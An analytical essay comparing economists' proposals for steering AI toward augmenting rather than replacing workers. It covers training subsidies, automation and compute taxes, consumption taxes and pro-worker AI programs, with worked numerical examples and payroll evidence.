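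Companies spend too little on training because trained workers can leave. Suppose a $10,000 course would raise an employee's output by $15,000, but there is an even chance that she will join a competitor as soon as she finishes. The company's expected benefit is only $7,500, so it cancels the course, although society would have gained $5,000 after costs. A subsidy of a little over $2,500 would make the course worthwhile for the company. The employee could pay for it herself, but Brynjolfsson notes that workers often lack the cash or credit.

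Brynjolfsson's 2021 advice to weaken noncompete clauses would make this problem worse. Letting employees join competitors more easily may spread knowledge faster, but it also gives companies less reason to train anyone, so the two policies should be adopted together.

A training subsidy targets augmentation better than a general tax break for wages, because it pays for skills that make workers more productive with machines. But a company could still use it to train ten people to supervise software that replaced a hundred others.

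### One worker's automation is another's augmentation

In *The Turing Transformation*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) object to steering researchers away from imitation. They argue that automating a rare skill can help the many people who lack it.

London taxi drivers, for instance, usually spent three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But almost anyone with a car could now do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone.

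Their model divides a job into a task that needs a rare skill and a task that anyone can do. A skilled worker who does both produces 1 unit. If AI takes over the skilled task, every worker can produce

2(1 − β)(1 − c)

after paying for the AI, where β is the share of output lost by splitting up the job and c is the cost of the AI per unit of output. Let 1 unit be worth $100 a day, and let β be 0.3 and c be 0.4. Each worker then produces $84. If one skilled driver had been earning $100 and two other people $60 each in different work, the driver loses $16 and the others gain $24 each. Total pay rises from $220 to $252. If everyone had the rare skill already, the same AI would only lower pay.

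The example shows that imitating a human skill need not hurt workers as a group. But in the model, workers keep everything that remains after paying for the AI. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's owners may have enough market power to take the gains, which is what Brynjolfsson fears. Uber also illustrates his point about knowledge, because drivers used to know the streets themselves and now depend on software that companies own.

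Agrawal and colleagues point out that augmentation also has losers. Computers did things no person could, yet they raised inequality because educated workers gained most from them. This is a strong objection to judging a technology by whether it copies people. It is a weaker objection to centaur evaluations, which measure how much a person adds, though they don't show which people will gain.

### Would equal taxes favor augmentation?

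Brynjolfsson accepts part of this criticism, so he prefers broad incentives to rules about particular technologies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026), an opinion article in Advisor Perspectives, is more pessimistic. Its central argument is that automating one task often frees a worker for others, so a policy cannot block automation without also blocking augmentation.

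A broad incentive blocks neither, but it can raise employment without raising augmentation. Suppose a tax reform cuts the cost of employing a clerk from $67,000 to $60,000 and raises the cost of AI by 5 percent. Two insurance offices compare their options:

| Option | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Office 1: AI alone | $100,000 | $105,000 |
| Office 1: one clerk with an AI assistant | $102,000 | $96,750 |
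| Office 2: one clerk with a stronger AI assistant | $127,000 | $123,000 |
| Office 2: two clerks without AI | $134,000 | $120,000 |

One office might switch from automation to augmentation, as Brynjolfsson hopes, while another might give up its AI assistant and hire another clerk. Both would employ more people, but only the first would make more use of augmentation.

The difference affects bargaining power. The second office's extra clerk has a job only as long as Congress keeps the tax break, so she depends on a political decision, much like someone living on redistributed income. A clerk whose skill makes the AI more useful is in a stronger position. Equal taxes therefore need to be combined with training and better tools to achieve what Brynjolfsson wants.

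### What payroll records show

If the distinction between automation and augmentation is useful, it should help predict who loses work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with records from the payroll company ADP. They first published the study in August 2025, and the latest revision extends it to June 2026. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms.

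They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew 10 percent in the other three. Relative to their starting levels, employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than in the others, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more off.

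Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated automation from augmentation using Anthropic's data on whether people in each occupation had its model Claude do tasks for them or worked through the tasks with it. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automating use. Augmenting use had no clear effect on them, but it was associated with growth about 2.4 points higher among workers aged 41 to 49. Newer data on Claude produced similar results.

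The distinction has some predictive value, but the results support only half of Brynjolfsson's argument. Automation is associated with fewer jobs for beginners, but augmentation isn't associated with more. The results also don't fit the optimism of Agrawal and colleagues, who cite a call center where AI advice helped the newest workers most. Helping beginners do a job better evidently doesn't guarantee that companies will hire more of them. A subsidy for training existing staff wouldn't reach beginners who were never hired.

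Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and there are good reasons for caution:

- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Their employment relative to the least exposed has dropped about 30 points since mid-2020, but the first 13 points only reversed that boom.
- Accounting for how many workers in an occupation have degrees halves the estimated decline, from 18 points to 9. Graduates may have had other troubles, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
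- A national survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points, which could be chance, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but were not looking. This finding is consistent with the ADP data if young people who miss out on jobs exposed to AI find other work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP data fell only 1.9 percent. Most likely, some companies have cut back on beginners in jobs that AI can do, and the ADP figures overstate how widespread this is.

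### A tax that adapts

This uncertainty is a problem for any policy that assumes AI will mainly replace workers. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) extended a standard model of automation to study what happens when that assumption is wrong. They found that an AI tax designed for AI that replaces labor does great harm if AI turns out to complement it, and that the opposite mistake does just as much harm.

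Their alternative is a rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidizes it when they rise. Congress would first equalize the taxes on capital and labor, as Brynjolfsson recommends. It would then create a national sales tax on AI use, and an independent body would adjust the rate, which could be negative, according to wages or to the unemployment that AI causes. Of the policies they compared, only this one left people better off in both worlds.

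The rule is attractive because nobody has to sort technologies or predict their effects, but it depends on a reliable indicator. The body would struggle to calculate the unemployment that AI causes, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot do so even with millions of payroll records. Wages are easier to measure but may react too late. In the ADP data, the base pay of young workers in exposed jobs has barely diverged from that of others, even as their employment fell behind. A rule tied to wages could have subsidized AI the whole time companies were hiring fewer beginners.

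### Can AI now do whole jobs?

In 2022 Brynjolfsson found it encouraging that whole jobs are hard to automate. He, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock had examined 950 occupations and found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most of them but could not do every task in any of them. Reading mammograms, for example, was only one of a radiologist's 27 tasks.

AI agents in late 2026 can carry out long sequences of office work, but they still make many mistakes. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks models on more than 600 requests at simulated companies by checking whether the right changes appear in the company's data. The best score is about 39 percent in human resources and 60 percent in another field. Zapier sells automation software, and its test covers neither physical work nor a complete job. Still, a company could hardly leave a whole department to an agent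 that fails most requests. The premise seems to hold for most jobs, though it now depends on error rates that could fall quickly.

His related claim, that automation is often harder than augmentation, now looks weaker. *How do AI agents do human work?*, a summary of research from 2025, reports that agents finished tasks 88 percent faster than people and at less than a tenth of the cost, but with worse results. People who used AI as an assistant worked 24 percent faster, while those who used it to automate their work became 18 percent slower because they had to change how they worked. Augmentation was the better choice for employers who cared about quality, but automation was far cheaper, and more employers will find it good enough as agents make fewer mistakes.

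Workers can also lose bargaining power long before AI does their whole job. If AI took over the tasks that fill 90 percent of a radiologist's day, one radiologist could do the work of ten. Hospitals would still need radiologists, and might pay the remaining ones very well, but they would need fewer unless demand for radiologists' work grew tenfold.

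## How do his proposals differ from those of Acemoglu and others who want to redirect technology?

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, is the best-known advocate of redirecting technology toward workers. He and Brynjolfsson agree on most of the diagnosis. Both think companies automate too much, and both blame the tax code and a research culture whose highest goal is to match or surpass people. They differ on how precisely the government should target its remedies.

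### The automation tax

Acemoglu and colleagues, who also estimated US tax rates, proposed an automation tax, an extra tax on capital used in tasks where people have the comparative advantage. Their model ranks every task in the economy from those machines do relatively best to those people do relatively best. Companies automate along this ranking until a machine costs as much as a worker. Replacing a worker at that point saves almost nothing, so it is an example of what Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call so-so automation.

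The worker in the earlier example costs a firm $67,100 and takes home $50,000. If a machine could do her job for $66,000, the firm would gain $1,100 by buying it. If she then found no other work, the government would lose $17,100 in tax. She would lose less than her full pay because she would get her time back. With the paper's figure of 15 percent for the flaw in the labor market, her loss would be $7,500. Society would be $23,500 worse off. Even if she had only a one-in-ten chance of staying out of work, the expected loss to her and the government, about $2,500 in total, would exceed the firm's gain.

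An automation tax prevents purchases like this one but allows more valuable ones. With a tax of 10.15 percent, a firm automates a task only if doing so cuts the task's cost by more than 10.15 percent, or about $6,800 in this example. The firm would still replace the worker with a $40,000 machine.

Capital in tasks that machines already do best escapes the extra tax, unlike under a general robot tax. Cheaper machines in those tasks help workers, since a factory that stamps more metal needs more people for the rest of the work. The model therefore recommends combining the automation tax with a small cut in the ordinary capital tax. The results below are changes from the tax system of the 2010s:

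| Policy | Employment | Labor share | Welfare, as a rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tax of 10.15% | +1.14% | +1.93 points | +0.09% |
| Automation tax of 12.9%, capital tax cut from 10% to 8.39% | +1.59% | +2.44 points | +0.14% |
| Automation tax of 13.07%, labor tax cut from 25.5% to 24.89% | +1.96% | +2.54 points | +0.18% |
| Best labor and capital taxes, no automation tax | +4.02% | +0.78 points | +0.38% |

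The last row supports Brynjolfsson's focus on ordinary taxes. Once labor and capital taxes are at their best levels, the prices firms pay for workers and machines reflect their value to society, so an automation tax has nothing left to correct. Employment and welfare also rise much more.

But the automation tax does far more for the labor share. The best ordinary taxes would recover about a ninth of the share that labor lost between 1980 and 2017, while the third policy would recover more than a third. A higher tax on all capital also makes machines more expensive in tasks that people can't easily take back, so firms keep the machines and spend more of their income on them. If Brynjolfsson cares more about bargaining power than about the number of jobs, he has reason to want more than equal treatment.

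### When equal treatment is not enough

Congress may never adopt the best ordinary taxes, since it has been cutting taxes on capital instead of raising them. Acemoglu and colleagues show that reducing automation improves welfare if politics keeps labor taxes too high, even when the government can set capital taxes freely, or if fear of capital flight keeps capital taxes too low. These cases describe American politics better than the ideal case, in which the government sets both taxes at their best levels.

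Equal taxes may also leave inventors working on the wrong technologies. Suppose a software company has always built tools that replace workers. Switching to tools that create new tasks for them would cost the company $40 million and bring the economy an extra $100 million in benefits, of which the company would receive $30 million. The company won't switch because it would lose $10 million, although society would gain $60 million. Fair taxes on software buyers don't solve this problem, because the company still bears the whole cost of switching and receives only part of the benefit.

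Acemoglu and colleagues compare redirecting technology with climate policy. Earlier work by Acemoglu and others found that when dirty technology has a head start, a carbon tax isn't enough and the government should also subsidize clean research. That finding weakens Brynjolfsson's comparison of his broad incentives to a carbon tax. But Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how large the subsidy for worker-friendly research should be or how long it should last.

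A serious practical problem with the automation tax is avoidance. Zwick expects firms to relabel their spending to escape the tax, as they have done to claim bonus depreciation. Consultants now help companies reclassify fixed parts of new buildings as short-lived equipment that qualifies for that tax break, and they have their own professional society.

Relabeling would probably be easier under an automation tax, because officials have no established rules for deciding which tasks people do relatively best. An insurer that replaced nine of its ten claims adjusters with software could describe the software as an assistant for the tenth. Officials would also have to revise their decisions whenever AI improved. Brynjolfsson doubts that governments can sort technologies in advance, and that doubt applies fully to an automation tax. It is a good reason to prefer his broader incentives, even though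 the automation tax looks better in the model.

### The program for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu's more recent program doesn't include an automation tax. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), he and fellow MIT economists David Autor and Simon Johnson propose equal marginal taxes on hiring and training workers and on buying equipment or software, which is essentially Brynjolfsson's position. Their other eight proposals would involve the government more directly in the choice of technology.

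They define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This is a stricter standard than augmentation. They imagine a headset that guides aircraft repairs so well that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do them. A second tool suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who still needs experience to use it. Both tools let a person do more, but the headset would make the mechanic's training almost worthless.

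Brynjolfsson's centaur evaluations might rank the headset highly, because neither the headset nor an untrained person can repair an airplane alone. That score would correctly reflect the need for a person, but almost anyone could fill the job, and a worker so easy to replace has little bargaining power. Acemoglu's standard therefore addresses the Turing Trap better than Brynjolfsson's own test. But it also counts against tools that open skilled work to more people, such as the digital maps that let millions drive for Uber.

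Joshua Gans, who used the example of London's taxi drivers to criticize Brynjolfsson, also criticizes this program. In *WTF is pro worker AI*, he complains that the paper leaves him unsure what pro-worker AI is. The complaint is partly fair. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson divide technological change into five kinds and say that only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, but a company can't easily know in advance whether its product will create them.

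They also give another reason why markets automate too much. Suppose workers at a very profitable company earn $80,000 but could earn only $60,000 elsewhere. A machine that does the same work for $70,000 saves the company $10,000 per worker, but the economy spends $70,000 to free up labor worth $60,000. They cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo that found firms do aim automation at such well-paid tasks. This adds a step missing from Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power, by showing how a company's pursuit of a larger share makes the economy as a whole poorer.

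#### Where the government is the customer

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson admit that technology that complements workers is hard to target in the abstract. Brynjolfsson responds with broad incentives, while they would concentrate on health care and education, where the government already pays much of the bill. Public insurance covers 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion Americans spend on health care, and public money covers 92 percent of school spending. Medicare could, for instance, pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with the help of AI. Federal incentives and penalties helped spread electronic health records from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all in less than a decade.

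This is the most practical part of the program, since an agency can judge the tools it buys without classifying every technology in the economy. The agency would need more staff who understand AI, so the three economists also propose a federal advisory division. The example of electronic records shows only that public money can spread a technology quickly, which could also happen with a badly chosen tool.

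They also want some federal spending on AI research, which was close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, to go to studying how AI can support people's decisions and learning. They suggest prize competitions as well, so that officials don't have to pick a winner at the start. Brynjolfsson hasn't asked for research money to be targeted in this way, but his benchmarks would serve a similar purpose to the prizes, with reputation as the reward instead of money.

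#### Power over technology

The largest difference is in how much power the proposals would give workers. Brynjolfsson warns about a company that trains a model on an employee's decisions and then no longer needs her, but he doesn't propose giving her any right over those decisions. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would change intellectual property law so that workers have more control over the use of their expertise. This would protect such an employee more directly than a tax break for wages. Employers could still require new hires to sign the right away, so the change would work only if the law limited such contracts.

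They also want unions and other groups to have a voice in how companies develop and use AI. Brynjolfsson moved partway toward this in his 2019 testimony but not in his 2022 essay. The essay also omits their proposal for stricter antitrust enforcement. They argue that a few dominant AI companies set the direction for start-ups, which build whatever those companies will buy. These omissions are important given how much Brynjolfsson fears concentrated power.

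Their last proposal is to loosen occupational licensing so that nurses or paralegals with AI tools can take on more advanced work. Brynjolfsson made a related argument in 2021 for removing barriers to changing jobs. His program includes training subsidies, a larger earned income tax credit and new benchmarks, none of which is among their nine proposals.

Both sets of proposals assume that people will remain useful for a long time. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that a tool that automates a task must be nearly flawless, while an assistant can help even if it often makes mistakes. This argument is sound, but it weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes. They think AI that surpasses people at everything is far off, whereas Brynjolfsson expects far more capable systems by 2030. Given his forecast, the institutions he leaves vague are needed more urgently.

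### A race between companies

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) make a different argument for an automation tax. They point out that workers are also customers, so a company that replaces its staff reduces its competitors' sales as well as its own.

Suppose, using the paper's illustrative values, that a worker earns $100,000 and AI can do her job for $30,000. She spends half her income on her industry's products, and after losing her job she replaces only 30 percent of her pay, so the industry loses $35,000 in sales. If the industry has ten equal companies, the one that replaced her saves $70,000 but bears only $3,500 of the lost sales, while its competitors bear the other $31,500.

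Each company automates until the cost of fitting AI into one more task outweighs its own gain. In the model, the shares of work that companies automate are:

Each company acting alone: (s − ℓ/N) / k

All companies acting together: (s − ℓ) / k

Here s is the saving per task, ℓ is the industry's lost sales per task, N is the number of companies, and k measures how quickly the cost of integrating AI rises. In the example, companies acting alone automate 1.9 times as much as would maximize their combined profit. Workers and owners both lose, but no company can profit by holding back while the others continue. A tax of $31,500 per automated task would make each company take the whole loss into account.

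Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare this tax with five alternatives and conclude that only the tax fully solves the problem. Retraining workers and giving them shares in their company help partly. A universal basic income supports demand but doesn't change how much a company gains by automating one more task. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of profit whatever the company decides, so the most profitable decision stays the same. Voluntary agreements fail because each company gains by breaking them.

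Their comparison leaves out Brynjolfsson's main instrument, lower taxes on labor. In their own formula, cutting the cost of keeping a worker by $31,500 would discourage automation as much as the tax, though the government would have to fund the cut instead of collecting revenue. This weakens the case for "only" an automation tax.

The basic mechanism also depends on strong assumptions. The model has one industry and one period, and it assumes at first that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. In the example above, the problem disappears if owners spend at least half of their profits that way. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement is still too small for the effect to be visible, and that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. The model is a useful warning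 about mass layoffs but doesn't justify a tax today.

It also complicates the case for antitrust. More competition among companies that use AI makes the race worse, because each company bears a smaller share of the lost demand. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want more competition among companies that develop AI, so the two arguments are compatible. But breaking up large employers could have the opposite effect from breaking up large AI developers.

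### Taxing computing power

Johnson has called a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation. Restrepo objects that it would also hit useful AI. A hospital's system for designing drugs might need far more computing power than a chatbot that replaces a hundred call center workers, and would therefore be taxed far more. Computing power is easier to measure than automation, but it is a poor guide to how many people a system displaces. Brynjolfsson's preference for correcting existing taxes makes more sense if the goal is to help workers, though a compute tax is easier to defend as a way to slow AI as a whole.

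Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also drawn on the argument that the tax code favors machines. By itself, that argument supports correcting the ordinary tax rates. Justifying a new tax on AI requires the further claim that Congress can't correct those rates or that companies would automate too much even if it did.

### Raising money instead of steering

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, address a different problem, which is how governments can raise revenue as AI reduces income from work. In *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), they explicitly set aside the use of taxes to steer technology and recommend moving from taxes on labor to taxes on consumption. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter article on the same research, they liken a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

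Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services when consumers buy them but leave business use untaxed. They would tax AI systems' capital, at about 4 percent a year in their simplest model, only if the systems came to run companies themselves and reinvest most of what they earned. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) supports consumption taxes during the transition but agrees that they may fail once AI can do nearly all work.

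A consumption tax would raise money without discouraging investment, but it wouldn't achieve the equal tax treatment of labor and capital that Brynjolfsson wants. As Korinek and Lockwood explain, a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a tax on the wealth people already have. It doesn't tax the ordinary return on a new machine. A worker who spends all her pay would owe less payroll tax but more consumption tax, so her employer would still have a tax reason to prefer the machine. The reform would reduce the machine's tax advantage only to the extent that revenue from taxing spending out of existing wealth funded a cut in the total tax on work.

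### How long should steering continue?

Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz (2020) also asked how to guide innovation toward higher demand for labor, two years before Brynjolfsson published *The Turing Trap*. In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek lists lower labor taxes, possible taxes on technology that purely replaces workers, and a voice for workers in company decisions. He would also have applicants for public research money assess how their inventions might affect different kinds of workers. This would be a modest way to direct research, though applicants who want funding have a reason to make their assessments optimistic.

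In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) conclude that steering is more valuable when safety nets are inefficient. As technology makes labor less valuable, steering at first becomes more useful, but past a critical point its benefits decline and the government should rely more on redistribution.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and the government wastes a third of the money it raises. It would have to raise $75,000 to replace her income, wasting $25,000. If a machine could do her job for $45,000, keeping her employed would cost society only $5,000, so steering would be the better policy. If the machine cost $5,000, keeping her employed would cost $45,000, so it would be cheaper to automate her job and replace her income.

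Brynjolfsson could accept every number in this example and still reject the conclusion, because it assumes that the government will keep paying the worker once it no longer needs her work. He doubts that it will. If he is right, steering remains worthwhile well past the point where it costs more than redistribution. But that cost keeps growing as machines get cheaper, so even he would eventually need institutions that protect people who have no economic leverage.

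| Who | What they would tax or fund | Purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson | Tax labor no more than capital; subsidize training | Keep people needed in production | Tax breaks for wages reward any employment, augmented or not |
| Acemoglu and colleagues (2020) | If the best ordinary taxes are out of reach, tax capital in tasks people do relatively best | Prevent automation that saves little | Firms can relabel their spending |
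| Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson | Tax labor and capital equally; fund AI that supports workers, especially in health care and education | Make expertise more valuable | Officials must recognize pro-worker AI |
| Johnson | Tax computing power | Slow automation | Also hits AI that helps workers |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Tax each automated task | Stop companies from destroying one another's sales | Assumes mass displacement that hasn't happened |
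| Korinek and Lockwood | Tax consumption now, and the capital of autonomous AI later | Replace lost revenue | Leaves much of the tilt toward machines |
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Cut labor taxes, possibly tax labor-replacing technology, and direct research money | Raise demand for labor while it is still valuable | Relies on redistribution in the end |
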